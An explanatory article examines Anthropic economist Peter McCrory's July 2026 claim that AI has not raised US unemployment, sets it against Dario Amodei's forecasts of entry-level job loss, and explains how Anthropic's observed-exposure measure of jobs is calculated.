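# Anthropic's July 2026 finding that AI has had no significant impact on the US labor market

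## What Peter McCrory wrote in July 2026

Peter McCrory is head of economics at Anthropic, the American AI company that makes the Claude language models. On 22 July 2026 he published an essay on the social network X titled "Why hasn't AI increased unemployment?" In the Fortune article *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes the essay's central claim that we "don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". The claim drew attention partly because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent.

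The essay is not an official Anthropic position. *Why AI Hasn’t Increased Unemployment, According to Anthropic* (2026), an episode of the podcast The AI Daily Brief, notes that McCrory's X profile describes his views as his own. McCrory presents the essay as an attempt to pull together 18 months of the company's economic research. It is not a new study, though he did rerun one important comparison on newer government data.

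McCrory gave a statement about the present, an explanation and a forecast. Any one of them could turn out wrong even if the other two are right.

The line in Fortune about AI's present effect covers the labor market as a whole. Elsewhere in the essay, McCrory is more careful and writes that in his view "AI has caused no material increase in the unemployment rate to date". Most of his evidence concerns unemployment rather than wages, hours, hiring or promotions, so it can support only the narrower claim. Even that claim, because of the word "material", allows for an effect too small to register in national statistics but perhaps serious for the people who lost their jobs.

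McCrory's explanation is that AI has so far been a "skill-biased, labor-augmenting" technology. Labor-augmenting means that it makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, and skill-biased means that skilled workers gain the most. This explanation could be wrong even if unemployment has not changed, because a new technology might leave unemployment unchanged for other reasons, most obviously slow adoption.

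"I don't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now", McCrory wrote, "at least not because of AI." Because the forecast is only about AI's effect, a recession in early 2027 could lift the unemployment rate to 6 percent without refuting it, and a boom could hide real losses to AI. Checking the forecast in July 2027 will therefore take more than the headline rate. 新智元's *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026), a Chinese summary of the essay, suggests watching whether unemployment in the jobs most exposed to AI starts to rise relative to unemployment in other jobs, and whether human expertise starts to matter less when AI agents do the work.

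### How the United States counts the unemployed

The unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly survey of tens of thousands of households. Interviewers ask what each adult was doing in one particular week. Anyone who did at least an hour of paid work counts as employed. To count as unemployed, a person must have had no job, been available for work and made some active effort to find it in the previous four weeks (people waiting for recall from a temporary layoff count without searching). These two groups together make up the labor force. Everyone else, including students, retired people and people who have given up looking, is outside it. The rate is then

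unemployment rate = unemployed ÷ (employed + unemployed).

In June 2026, 7.1 million people were unemployed, according to the recruitment-industry publisher Hunt Scanlon's *June Hiring Cools While Unemployment Holds at 4.2 Percent* (2026). At a rate of 4.2 percent, that implies a labor force of about 170 million. Roughly 170,000 workers could therefore lose their jobs to AI before the published rate moved by a tenth of a point. Amodei's numbers would mean between 17 and 34 million people out of work.

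The government's monthly jobs report combines the CPS with a payroll survey of businesses and public agencies. The payroll survey counts jobs, so a person with two jobs appears twice, and it leaves out farm workers and the self-employed. It is the source of the number of jobs that news reports say the economy "added" last month. It doesn't track who is looking for work, and it sorts jobs by industry rather than occupation, so a hospital's programmers and nurses are counted together. The comparison at the center of McCrory's case has to rely on the CPS because it records occupations, including the last occupation of unemployed people who have worked before.

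A third source, O*NET, is the US Labor Department's database of occupations and the typical tasks in each one. Researchers can assess whether a language model can do each task, or whether people already use one for it, and add up the answers to get an exposure score for the occupation. They can then match these scores to CPS data to see whether people in exposed jobs are losing them faster than other workers.

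### The labor market in mid-2026

McCrory first argues that the American labor market was healthy, or at least stable. Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June, a level he says the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, considers consistent with full employment. Economists use "full employment" to mean the lowest unemployment rate the economy can sustain without pushing up inflation. That rate is above zero because some people are always between jobs or newly looking for work.

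He adds several other indicators:

| Indicator | McCrory's reading | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.2 percent in June 2026 | Share of the labor force without a job and looking |
| Job openings per unemployed person | Just over 1 in April 2026 | Demand for workers against supply |
| Prime-age employment | Close to multi-decade highs | Share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job |
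| Initial jobless claims | Stably low for four years | New applications for unemployment insurance, and so mostly layoffs |

Official figures from around the same time support the ratio of openings to unemployed people. The US Congress Joint Economic Committee's *57k jobs added in june as unemployment rate ticks down* puts job openings at 7.59 million in May, or about 1.07 for each of June's 7.1 million unemployed people. 新智元 reports that the essay also cites as a sign of health the postings for software engineering, an occupation closer to the jobs people worry about, which had been recovering since May 2025 and had risen by more than the average for other occupations. Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026), another summary, adds that workers were not switching occupations any faster than before. This matters because unemployment figures would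 miss displaced workers who quickly found a different kind of job.

The labor market was weaker in June than the 4.2 percent unemployment rate suggests. The rate fell from 4.3 percent in May, but not because more people found work. The St. Louis Fed's *Flash Report* (2026) attributes the decline mainly to fewer people entering the labor force and more unemployed people giving up their job search. If 100,000 of the 7.1 million unemployed stop looking, the rate drops from about 4.19 to 4.13 percent without anyone being hired. Labor force participation, the share of adults who are working or looking for work, fell by 0.3 percentage points in June to 61.5 percent, the lowest since March 2021 according to Xinhua's *U.S. job growth slows sharply in June, missing forecasts* (2026). That drop is equivalent to about 800,000 people.

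The payroll survey was weak too. Employers added 57,000 jobs in June, about half of what forecasters had expected, and the government cut its earlier figures for April and May by a total of 74,000. None of this points to AI in particular. Leisure and hospitality, which is not where one would first expect language models to affect jobs, lost 61,000, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) shows that professional and business services were still growing.

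The fall in participation probably doesn't weaken McCrory's argument very much, because of the prime-age figure, which is the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have jobs. A person who gives up looking for work still lowers that share, and retirement barely affects it. If AI had driven large numbers of mid-career workers out of the labor force, the share should have dropped. But it leaves out almost everyone just finishing college. Jobless claims miss this group too, since people who have never held a job generally cannot claim unemployment insurance. McCrory's indicators therefore work best for established workers and worst for people trying to get a first job.

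### Why an effect should be visible by now

McCrory thinks AI is already big enough that a calm labor market is evidence about its effects. He writes that about 20 percent of American firms use AI in at least one business function, and that the share is 40 percent in the information sector, which makes up 5.5 percent of GDP. He also cites an estimate that quality-adjusted AI output, which counts better models as more output, grew by over 2,000 percent a year in both 2024 and 2025, though from a small base.

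He also sees early signs in productivity. Output per hour worked grew by 2.0 percent a year between early 2022 and early 2026, compared with 1.6 percent in the four years before the pandemic. Over four years, the difference adds about 1.5 percent to output per hour. According to Peregian Digital Hub's summary, the gains in total factor productivity, the growth not explained by extra labor and equipment, were more modest.

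I would not lean hard on either set of numbers.

Productivity rises when workers get more done and when a firm produces the same amount with fewer workers, so faster productivity growth is equally consistent with augmentation and displacement. If 20 percent of firms use AI, adoption is still too low for the lack of a visible effect on unemployment to be surprising. The 40 percent of firms using it in the information sector is better evidence, and a reason to look at particular groups of workers before the whole economy. McCrory does this and reports that, relative to everyone else, unemployment has not worsened for workers whose tasks people often use Claude to automate.

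### The explanation, and McCrory's doubts

McCrory begins his explanation of why AI has had no significant effect by noting that there is no occupation in the O*NET database for which Claude systematically handles every task. Some of the remaining tasks involve coordinating with other people, meeting them in person or dealing with the physical world. He also calls the capabilities of AI systems "stubbornly jagged", meaning that a model can be excellent at one task and poor at another that looks no harder. Someone has to direct the system and catch its errors, and people who know the subject do this better.

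The O*NET observation is a fairly weak test on its own, because an employer could halve a customer support team without software that does everything the team does. McCrory's argument also depends on the claim that jobs change as parts of them are automated, with workers moving into the remaining tasks and taking on new ones. He makes this claim when he writes that jobs are not fixed bundles of tasks.

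He also says the argument is weaker for technical writers, data entry workers, customer support representatives and computer programmers, because AI can reliably handle the core of those jobs. He reports no rise in unemployment in such roles so far, but notes that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects occupations with more AI use to grow more slowly through 2034.

McCrory's main reservation about the present is that hiring of young workers into jobs highly exposed to AI appears to have weakened over the past year or so, which agrees with research from Stanford University. He calls the evidence suggestive and is reluctant to blame AI. He points out that since 2022 the United States has gone through its largest labor market slowdown on record outside a recession, amid rising interest rates, trade wars and the unwinding of the pandemic. Employers have hired little and fired little, which is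 hardest on people at the start of their careers, with or without AI. His caution is reasonable, but the same turbulence also makes it hard to rule out a small effect of AI on unemployment.

The larger doubt is about the future, when AI may begin to automate innovation itself, including the development of better AI, known as recursive self-improvement. McCrory writes that in otherwise standard economic models this can produce a "singularity", meaning infinite growth in finite time. He thinks that essential tasks that nobody manages to automate would prevent it. These weak links would hold back growth, and they could also keep a large share of income flowing to workers for a long time. But this depends on the weak links lasting, and McCrory expects the models to get much better. He allows that AI may become less of an aid to workers as its abilities become less uneven. His forecast covers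 only one year, and he seems unwilling to extend the pattern much further.

### Reception

Much of the early response was friendly. IT之家's *Anthropic首席经济学家：短期内AI不会取代大量工作岗位* (2026) reported the day after the essay appeared that Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, had shared it. The investor Mark Cuban replied to Levie that models do not know the consequences of their actions and learn of events too late, whereas "people know what will get them fired", according to Benzinga's *Mark Cuban Says AI Will Probably Never Learn These Two Skills* (2026). Cuban expects these gaps to last for a very long time, perhaps forever, which is a stronger claim than anything in McCrory's essay supports.

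Andy Hall of Stanford had earlier predicted that a real political backlash against AI would come once unemployment rose by a couple of percentage points. He read the essay as explaining why that had not happened. Trace Cohen raised the most useful objection, writing that the effect "may show up first in hiring, not layoffs", through fewer junior roles and slower replacement of people who leave. Unemployment could stay near 4 percent despite a good deal of this, particularly if some people who can't find work stop looking.

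Fortune read the essay mainly as a partial rebuttal of Amodei. Its headline introduces an explanation of why "we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath", followed by "yet". Lichtenberg argues in the article that McCrory's data cast doubt on the size and timing of Amodei's original scenario but don't prove him wrong outright.

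## What Dario Amodei has forecast

Amodei made his best-known forecast in a May 2025 interview with the news site Axios, warning that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) paraphrases this forecast and gives no calculation for the figures. The closest direct quotation describes a scenario in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10 percent a year and "20% of people don't have jobs".

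According to the article, employers would first stop creating positions, then stop replacing people who leave, and only then give existing jobs to AI agents, systems that work with little supervision. If that order is right, hiring should weaken well before unemployment rises. Trace Cohen later made the same point in reply to McCrory.

### From May 2025 to December 2026

Amodei has since repeated the warning many times, sometimes in different forms. In a 2025 CNN interview carried by ABC17 News, he did not say exactly when jobs would become obsolete, but he expected AI to outperform people "at almost all intellectual tasks". Later that year, at a conference in Washington, he said of AI replacing jobs that "this is already happening", according to the Texas television station KVIA. Because this claim is about the present, it can be tested against labor market data.

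In November 2025 Amodei told CBS's *60 Minutes* that AI models were "already quite good at" much of what entry-level consultants, lawyers and financial professionals do. Rude Vulture's *AI Could Eliminate Half of Entry-Level White-Collar Jobs* quotes the remark.

Amodei's longest treatment of the risks is *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), an essay of some 20,000 words from January 2026. He begins by warning against "doomerism", which he defines as treating AI risk as a quasi-religious matter, but he was still gloomy about jobs. As Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him, AI "will disrupt 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs over 1–5 years", even though AI "more capable than everyone" may be only one or two years away. "Disrupt" is a weaker word than "wipe out", and the two timelines imply that he expects the labor market to lag behind the technology, possibly by several years.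 He also called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" in the essay and worried that the people it displaces could form an "unemployed or very-low-wage 'underclass'", a phrase that the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya quotes.

At an Anthropic event in New York in May 2026 with Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, Amodei said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, "everyone does the 10% of the job", which then expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presented this as a change of narrative, but he had made nearly the same argument in 2025. City AM's *Anthropic boss ‘concerned’ about AI’s impact on jobs* quotes him saying that year that a company where Claude writes 90 percent of the code usually needs "just as many" software engineers. In May he still warned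 that AI "is moving faster than all these previous technologies" and that the strain could cause a "big disruption".

A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei again emphasized the risk of job loss. He denied that he was trying to be a "prophet of doom", but saw "a decent possibility" of significant, enduring job loss despite everyone's efforts. He thought such loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", because AI replicates human cognition so broadly. He gave no number or date for the losses.

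Jobs have been less prominent in his statements since then. In September, he called for the industry to slow down because of alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). In late November, Puri (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*, reported the warning about entry-level work again. In early December, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (2026), he said that risks to employment may limit how fast the United States deploys AI, but he opposed a unilateral pause by American companies.

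| Date | Forecast | Window |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone; unemployment of 10 to 20 percent | May 2026 to May 2030 |
| January 2026 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs disrupted | January 2027 to January 2031 |
| January 2026 | Possibly AI "more capable than everyone" | January 2027 to January 2028 |
| June 2026 | "Decent possibility" of enduring job loss | None |
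| November 2026 | Crisis in entry-level white-collar work | To November 2031, if counted from the report |

The deadline moves each time Amodei restates his forecast. Revising a forecast isn't dishonest, but one that is always up to five years away can never be proved wrong. The May 2025 version is the one to check, because it gives both an unemployment rate and a date.

### Why he thinks AI is different

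Amodei argues that AI's effects will be "much broader" and "much faster" than those of earlier technologies (January essay, quoted in Small Wars Journal, 2026). He is answering the standard objection that machines have been destroying jobs for two centuries without causing lasting mass unemployment. Economists call the opposite belief, that there is only a fixed amount of work, the lump of labor fallacy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On the Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei addresses this history before making his own case.

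AI's breadth matters because it limits where displaced workers can go next. A bookkeeper who lost work to the spreadsheet could move into financial analysis, which needed similar abilities and which the spreadsheet could not do alone. If one AI system can do bookkeeping, financial analysis and junior legal work, displaced workers lose their most obvious alternatives at the same time. Amodei adds in the January essay that AI could take the new jobs that growth creates. He also expects AI to progress from less skilled to more skilled work, which would make retraining a poor defense.

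In May Amodei cited the Jevons paradox, named after the 19th-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Cheaper legal work might likewise lead people to buy so much more of it that the number of lawyers grows. But this would take time, because clients have to discover the cheaper service, firms have to expand and workers have to retrain. Lichtenberg points out that under the condition Amodei described in his remark about speed, the growth would come too late for people who lose their jobs in the meantime.

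The weak step in Amodei's argument is from displacement to unemployment. Someone shut out of office work can still take a job in a warehouse or a care home, probably for less money. Amodei's phrase "unemployed or very-low-wage" covers both outcomes, but breadth and speed alone do not determine how many people end up in each. Everything he describes could happen with most of the harm being lower wages rather than unemployment.

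Amodei's argument also depends on the gaps in AI's abilities closing. This is his main disagreement with McCrory, who thinks essential tasks that resist automation could protect workers' incomes for a long time. Mowshowitz, by contrast, finds Amodei too cautious and calls his case "highly tentative and conservative". Mowshowitz thinks that if AI does become better than everyone at nearly everything, it is strange to expect a disrupted job market in a world that otherwise looks much the same.

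### What 10 to 20 percent would mean

In November 2026 the United States had 6.9 million unemployed people in a labor force of about 172 million, a rate of 4.0 percent. The number of unemployed would have to grow by about 245,000 a month for three and a half years to reach Amodei's lower figure of 17 million by May 2030. Reaching his upper figure of 34 million would require growth of about 650,000 a month.

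Unemployment reached 10 percent in October 2009, after the financial crisis, and nearly 15 percent in April 2020, during the pandemic. It has not reached 20 percent since the Great Depression.

The two parts of the May 2025 forecast do not fit together very well at the top of its unemployment range. If AI eliminated half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and nobody who lost one found other work, there would have to be about 20 million such jobs to begin with, or 12 percent of the labor force, to add 10 million people to the unemployed. That is conceivable. Reaching 20 percent unemployment, or 34 million people, would require about 55 million such jobs, nearly a third of the labor force. Entry-level white-collar jobs cannot make up that large a share, so 20 percent unemployment would also require heavy losses among experienced or manual workers, or a slump in spending that destroyed other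 jobs.

### Whether the two men contradict each other

McCrory described the labor market up to mid-2026 and expected AI to have no noticeable effect on unemployment before July 2027. That conflicts with Amodei's forecast for the near future, but most of Amodei's window falls later, in the almost three years after July 2027.

The fastest version of the warning did not come true, since unemployment was 4.3 percent in May 2026, one year after the Axios interview. The deadline for a two-year version, with 10 percent unemployment by May 2027, has not passed, but meeting it would require another 10 million unemployed people within six months of November 2026, and McCrory's forecast contradicts it.

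The data also count against a steady rise in unemployment. The rate was a little over 4 percent when Amodei spoke. If it had been rising in a straight line toward 10 percent in May 2030, the slowest and mildest case he gave, it would have been close to 6 percent by November 2026. It was 4.0 percent. A sudden jump after years of little change would still fit the data, and is arguably closer to what he meant, since the Axios article describes business leaders turning to AI "almost overnight". That forecast is hard to check in advance because the labor market could be just as calm whether or not a jump was coming. The best early evidence would be in hiring.

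Whether Amodei was right that AI was already replacing jobs depends on how much replacement he meant. Some employers have surely cut positions because of AI, and national statistics cannot rule that out. But replacement large enough to raise unemployment in the most exposed occupations should be visible, and McCrory reports no relative worsening there. Lichtenberg's July article treats this result as the strongest evidence against describing AI as a general labor substitute. That goes a bit far, because in January Amodei was mostly describing systems he expected to exist later. McCrory's result would be very hard to explain if AI were already a general substitute, but it is much weaker evidence against AI becoming one in 2028.

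Unemployment figures provide almost no evidence for or against the forecast about entry-level jobs, because a company can stop hiring graduates without dismissing anybody. Current data can't test the June statement about enduring job loss, because it sets no date for that loss.

Amodei's and McCrory's explanations differ less than their headlines suggest. In May, Amodei described people doing the remaining 10 percent and producing far more, which is close to McCrory's account of a technology that makes workers more productive. McCrory accepts that AI may help workers less as its abilities become more even. Believing that AI assists most workers in 2026 is consistent with believing that it will replace many of them in 2029. The two men disagree about how likely that replacement is, and neither has published a probability for it.

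### The policies Anthropic attaches to the warning

Anthropic published an Economic Policy Framework (Anthropic, 2026) alongside Amodei's June essay. The framework cites research by McCrory and a colleague as evidence of weaker employment growth among entry-level workers in exposed occupations, so McCrory's work was already part of the case for preparing. It sorts its proposals into three tiers by the severity of the disruption, with the unemployment rate as the main trigger, but does not forecast which scenario will occur.

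The first tier assumes unemployment of about 5 percent, with normal headline figures but workers' skills losing value. Anthropic's main proposal is to give every American a capital account. The federal government already seeds such accounts for newborns, and Anthropic would extend them to young adults and workers in occupations exposed to AI, and eventually to everyone of working age. The accounts could hold shares in AI companies, and people could draw on them to retrain or move. The company also proposes wage insurance, which would temporarily top up the pay of displaced workers who take lower-paid jobs. It acknowledges that the American evidence is encouraging but that studies from Canada and Germany are less so. Other measures include tax credits for firms that move staff into new roles instead of dismissing them, and grants for training connected to particular employers.

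If unemployment reached about 10 percent, the bottom of Amodei's range, Anthropic would have the government extend unemployment insurance automatically, without waiting for Congress. It would also have the government make monthly payments to people who have used up their benefits and to people who have looked for a first job without finding one, whom ordinary unemployment insurance doesn't cover.

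Anthropic also writes that at this level it would support regulations and incentives that "manage the pace of displacement". These would have to apply to every company, since a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others. This is a substantial concession for a company that sells automation, though it has no effect on the company until unemployment more than doubles. Amodei's December comments on the pace of deployment and against a unilateral pause follow the same logic.

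The third tier begins when unemployment exceeds "historical peaks". Anthropic doesn't name the peaks, so the threshold is vague. A rate of 20 percent would be a postwar record but still below the 1930s peak. The company lists ideas for this tier without endorsing any of them, including universal basic income, public funds that invest in AI, higher taxes on capital gains and levies on AI use. Amodei had suggested one such levy to Axios in 2025, a "token tax" that would take perhaps 3 percent of the revenue AI companies earn from the use of their models.

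Unemployment is a convenient but probably late trigger. If employers stop hiring long before they dismiss people, as in the scenario Axios described, the unemployment rate will stay low through the first phase of the damage. Unemployment also rises in ordinary recessions. Anthropic recommends watching labor force participation, wages and labor's share of national income as well, but sets no thresholds for them. Unemployment was 4.2 percent in the month of publication, so the country had not reached the first tier. But the capital accounts help only if they have years to grow, so Anthropic is asking for money before any harm is visible. McCrory's finding doesn't weaken that reasoning, but it makes the request harder to sell politically.

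Amodei expects policy mainly to buy time. In the June essay he ranks meaning and purpose above income and thinks society, not government, will have to work out how people find them. He also hopes companies will use AI to do more with the staff they have. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) describes similar remedies in the January essay, where Amodei wanted to steer businesses from "cost savings" toward "innovation" and supported progressive taxation. Mowshowitz replies that redistribution can keep people comfortable but doesn't protect their jobs, and that protecting jobs would take outright restrictions on AI.

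### Anthropic's incentives

Anthropic sells the technology whose effects Amodei forecasts and McCrory measures. Businesses provided roughly 80 percent of its revenue in early 2026, according to Scientific American. When Amodei warns that AI can do the work of junior lawyers and analysts, he is also describing a product these customers can buy. CNN (2025) complained that his warnings felt "more like an ad than a PSA" and asked him to show his work. Amodei told Axios that skeptics who accuse him of hype should ask themselves "what if they're right?", which doesn't explain how he reached his forecasts. His support for a tax on his own company's revenue is better evidence that he is sincere.

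A company preparing to sell shares also has reasons to play the danger down, because talk of mass unemployment invites regulation and public anger. Lichtenberg wrote that Amodei's softer tone in May meant either that he had changed his mind on the evidence or that the old message had become too damaging. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026) cites a Business Insider report that AI executives, including Amodei, had begun talking more about shared benefits as their companies prepared to go public. McCrory's essay appeared in the same period. By late November, Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) was describing Anthropic as a public company worth $1 trillion.

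The stock market explanation fits Amodei's behavior badly, however. He raised lasting job loss again in June, with the share sale still ahead. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation of a profile in The Information, reports that he rejected a board member's proposal for a campaign about AI's benefits. Anthropic later ran a World Cup advertisement that opened with gloomy images, including a row of gravestones. The same profile reports that he had the company's economists model what a "singularity" would do to GDP and unemployment. An executive who wanted only reassuring research would be unlikely to commission that work.

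Deep Ganguli, who leads the Anthropic team that studies AI's effects on society, has acknowledged the conflict between warning of job losses and building the tools that could cause them. "It feels like we might be speaking out of both sides of our mouths," he told TIME in March 2026, according to Hvylya. He said this four months before McCrory's essay, so he was not commenting on the gap between McCrory's view and Amodei's. In *It’s their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, a profile of his team, Ganguli describes his job as finding "inconvenient truths" that AI companies have incentives not to publicize.

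People outside Anthropic cannot tell how much these pressures affect what its staff choose to study or publish. They can check McCrory's unemployment figures, which come from a government survey, but they would find it harder to check which jobs count as exposed to AI, because that depends partly on Anthropic's own records of how people use Claude.

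## How Anthropic measures which jobs are exposed to AI

In his comparison, McCrory uses a measure called observed exposure to decide which jobs count as exposed to AI. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) published it in March in *Labor market impacts of AI*. It is roughly the share of a job's tasks for which people already use Claude at work, with extra weight for tasks they hand over completely. Anthropic has released the scores for tasks and occupations.

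Much of the earlier research used theoretical exposure, the share of a job's tasks that a language model could speed up substantially. But people do not use AI for everything it could do. A model could plausibly help pharmacists authorize drug refills, for example, yet Massenkoff and McCrory found no sign of anyone using Claude for this. Legal rules, missing software and the need for a person to check the result can all limit use.

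### Building the score

The measure starts with O*NET, which lists about 800 occupations and nearly 18,000 distinct tasks. For each task, Massenkoff and McCrory use a score that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023. The score is 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time the task takes, 0.5 if that would require additional software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. Eloundou and colleagues got these scores by having GPT-4, an OpenAI model, rate the description of each task, not by measuring time saved.

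The next input is usage data from the Anthropic Economic Index, the company's series of reports on what people and businesses use Claude for. The data come from samples taken in August and November 2025, in which software assigned each conversation to an O*NET task. A task counts only if it has at least 100 work-related observations. That is about 0.0025 percent of the traffic, which implies a total of roughly 4 million observations. These include conversations in the Claude app and requests through the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software.

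Anthropic then weights each task by how people use Claude for it. Augmentative use, where a person works on the task together with Claude, gets half weight, and fully automated use gets full weight. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) counts a conversation as automated when the user leaves the task to Claude with little further input, as in "translate this document". All API use counts as automated.

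Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, reproduce the formula from Anthropic's appendix. In words, it is

task score = (at least 100 work uses?) × (Eloundou score at least 0.5?) × automation weight,

where each question contributes 1 for yes and 0 for no, and

automation weight = ½ + ½ × (automated work conversations + API uses) ÷ (all work conversations + API uses).

A job's observed exposure is the average of its task scores, weighted by the share of working time each task takes. Massenkoff and McCrory had Claude estimate those time shares.

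Take an invented job, an insurance claims assistant with four tasks:

| Task | Share of time | Eloundou score | Work use of Claude | Task score | Adds to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write letters to customers | 40% | 1 | 600 conversations, half of them automated, and 400 API uses | 0.85 | 34 points |
| Compare claims with policy records | 25% | 0.5 | 200 conversations, a fifth of them automated | 0.60 | 15 points |
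| Summarize medical reports | 15% | 1 | 60 conversations | 0 | 0 |
| Inspect damaged cars | 20% | 0 | None | 0 | 0 |

For the letters, 300 automated conversations and 400 API uses make up 70 percent of all use, so the weight is ½ + ½ × 0.7, or 0.85. People use Claude to some extent for tasks that fill 65 percent of the assistant's time, and the formula lowers this to an observed exposure of 49 percent because some of the use is collaborative. The 49 percent is not the share of the job's work that AI does.

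The formula uses the Eloundou score only to determine whether a task can count. For example, the task of comparing claims with records scores 0.5, but the formula treats it the same as a task that scores 1.

### Which jobs score highest

Claude covers 33 percent of the work in computer and mathematical jobs, against a theoretical 94 percent. The theoretical figures are also high for management (91 percent), office and administrative support (90 percent) and legal jobs (89 percent), according to Euronews (2026), and lower for sales (62 percent).

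Massenkoff and McCrory conclude that AI is far from reaching its theoretical capability. That is probably right, but the size of the gap depends partly on how they count. They give collaborative use half weight, so a score of 33 percent means people use Claude for tasks that take up between 33 and 66 percent of working time. The theoretical figures, however, seem to give full weight to tasks that would need extra software. Mouchel and colleagues give those tasks half weight and get an average Eloundou score of 0.49 for legal jobs, compared with Anthropic's 89 percent.

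Computer programmers are the most exposed occupation, at 75 percent. Customer service representatives follow at 70 percent, according to The Decoder, and data entry keyers at 67 percent. Customer service ranks high because its main tasks increasingly appear in API traffic, which suggests that companies are building Claude into their support systems.

At the other end, 30 percent of workers are in jobs with a score of zero, including cooks, bartenders, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics. By Mouchel and colleagues' count, only 1,354 of the roughly 18,000 tasks have a positive score, so a job's exposure depends on how much working time goes to those tasks.

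Massenkoff and McCrory compared the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with the 30 percent who had zero exposure, using CPS data from just before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The most exposed workers earned 47 percent more on average, and 17.4 percent of them had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5 percent of the unexposed workers. They were also older and 16 percentage points more likely to be women. The differences in pay and education make the groups hard to compare, because professionals and dishwashers would fare differently in a recession or a pandemic even without AI.

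### The check against official job projections

Massenkoff and McCrory tested their scores against the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections for 2024 to 2034. Projected employment growth is 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 additional points of exposure. On this pattern, programming jobs, at 75 percent exposure, would grow about 4.5 points less over the decade than jobs with zero exposure. They call the relationship slight. They found no such relationship with the Eloundou scores alone, which is some evidence that the usage data add information.

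The comparison is still with a government forecast rather than with what has happened to workers. Massenkoff and McCrory note that the government's past occupational forecasts added little beyond extending existing trends. The forecasters may also have considered AI when they lowered their projections for some of the same jobs, in which case the exposure measure and the forecast would agree because they rest on the same assumption.

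### Claude's users are not the workforce

The usage data cover only Claude, whose users are not representative of the US workforce. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32 percent of conversations in the consumer app and 52 percent of enterprise use, but only 3.4 percent of US employment. Food preparation workers hold 8.8 percent of jobs but generate 0.7 percent of conversations.

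When Yin and Ogut reweight the scores to match the workforce, customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers replace statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries at the top of the ranking. The relationship between the scores and the official job projections also shrinks by 45 percent.

This correction probably goes too far. Yin and Ogut describe Anthropic's measure as weighting the Eloundou scores by each occupation's share of conversations, but in the formula above, use beyond the 100th observation raises a task's score only if that additional use is more automated. Heavy use by programmers therefore inflates their exposure much less than the raw shares suggest. The high rank of cashiers after reweighting also seems to reflect how many cashiers there are more than what a language model can do at a checkout.

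The threshold still introduces a bias. If workers in an occupation use a different AI product, their tasks may never reach 100 observations on Claude. Mouchel and colleagues give the example of lawyers, who may rely on specialized legal services. The API data also include only traffic sent directly to Anthropic, so businesses that reach Claude through another company are missing.

Anthropic generally doesn't know what job a user has, so it classifies the task and credits it to the occupations that normally perform it. If a manager has Claude write a small program, that counts as exposure for programmers. In the company's June survey of users, managers made up 23 percent of respondents, but management tasks accounted for 4 percent of sessions. Anthropic infers that managers use Claude for other tasks.

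Matching conversations to tasks introduces errors too. Yin and Ogut cite research on ChatGPT that assigned more than 15 percent of chats to the task of editing written materials, although only 1.6 percent of workers are in occupations that include that task.

### Old scores, rare tasks and the meaning of "automated"

The Eloundou scores look badly out of date. The rating instructions were written for a model that could take in no more than 2,000 words and had no access to recent facts, whereas AI agents in 2026 can search the web and operate software for hours. A task with a score of 0 never counts as exposed, however much people use Claude for it, so observed exposure could be far too low.

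Excluding tasks with a score of 0 appears to distort the measure only slightly. Only 3 percent of Claude use falls on those tasks. Mouchel and colleagues also had seven newer models rate every task again, assuming an up-to-date agent, and the models' combined ratings moved only 170 of 8,036 tasks out of the lowest category. The models are fairly small and may underestimate what the best systems can do, but the result suggests that most of the excluded tasks are physical or in-person work that language models still cannot speed up much.

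The age of the scores matters more for theoretical exposure. In the new ratings, court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, while paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86.

Because of the threshold of 100 observations, a task can score zero even when people use Claude for it, which is quite likely in small occupations. In the invented job, summarizing medical reports scored zero with 60 conversations. Another 40, all collaborative, would raise the job's exposure from 49 to 56.5 percent. Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that they made judgment calls at every step, and report that the ranking of jobs barely changes when they make different ones. This is reassuring about the threshold, but it cannot correct for work that people do with other companies' AI.

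The March formula also does not include how well Claude does the task, so frequent use counts in full even if the results are poor. Anthropic's earlier measure of job exposure, used in its January 2026 Economic Index report, did take Claude's success rate into account.

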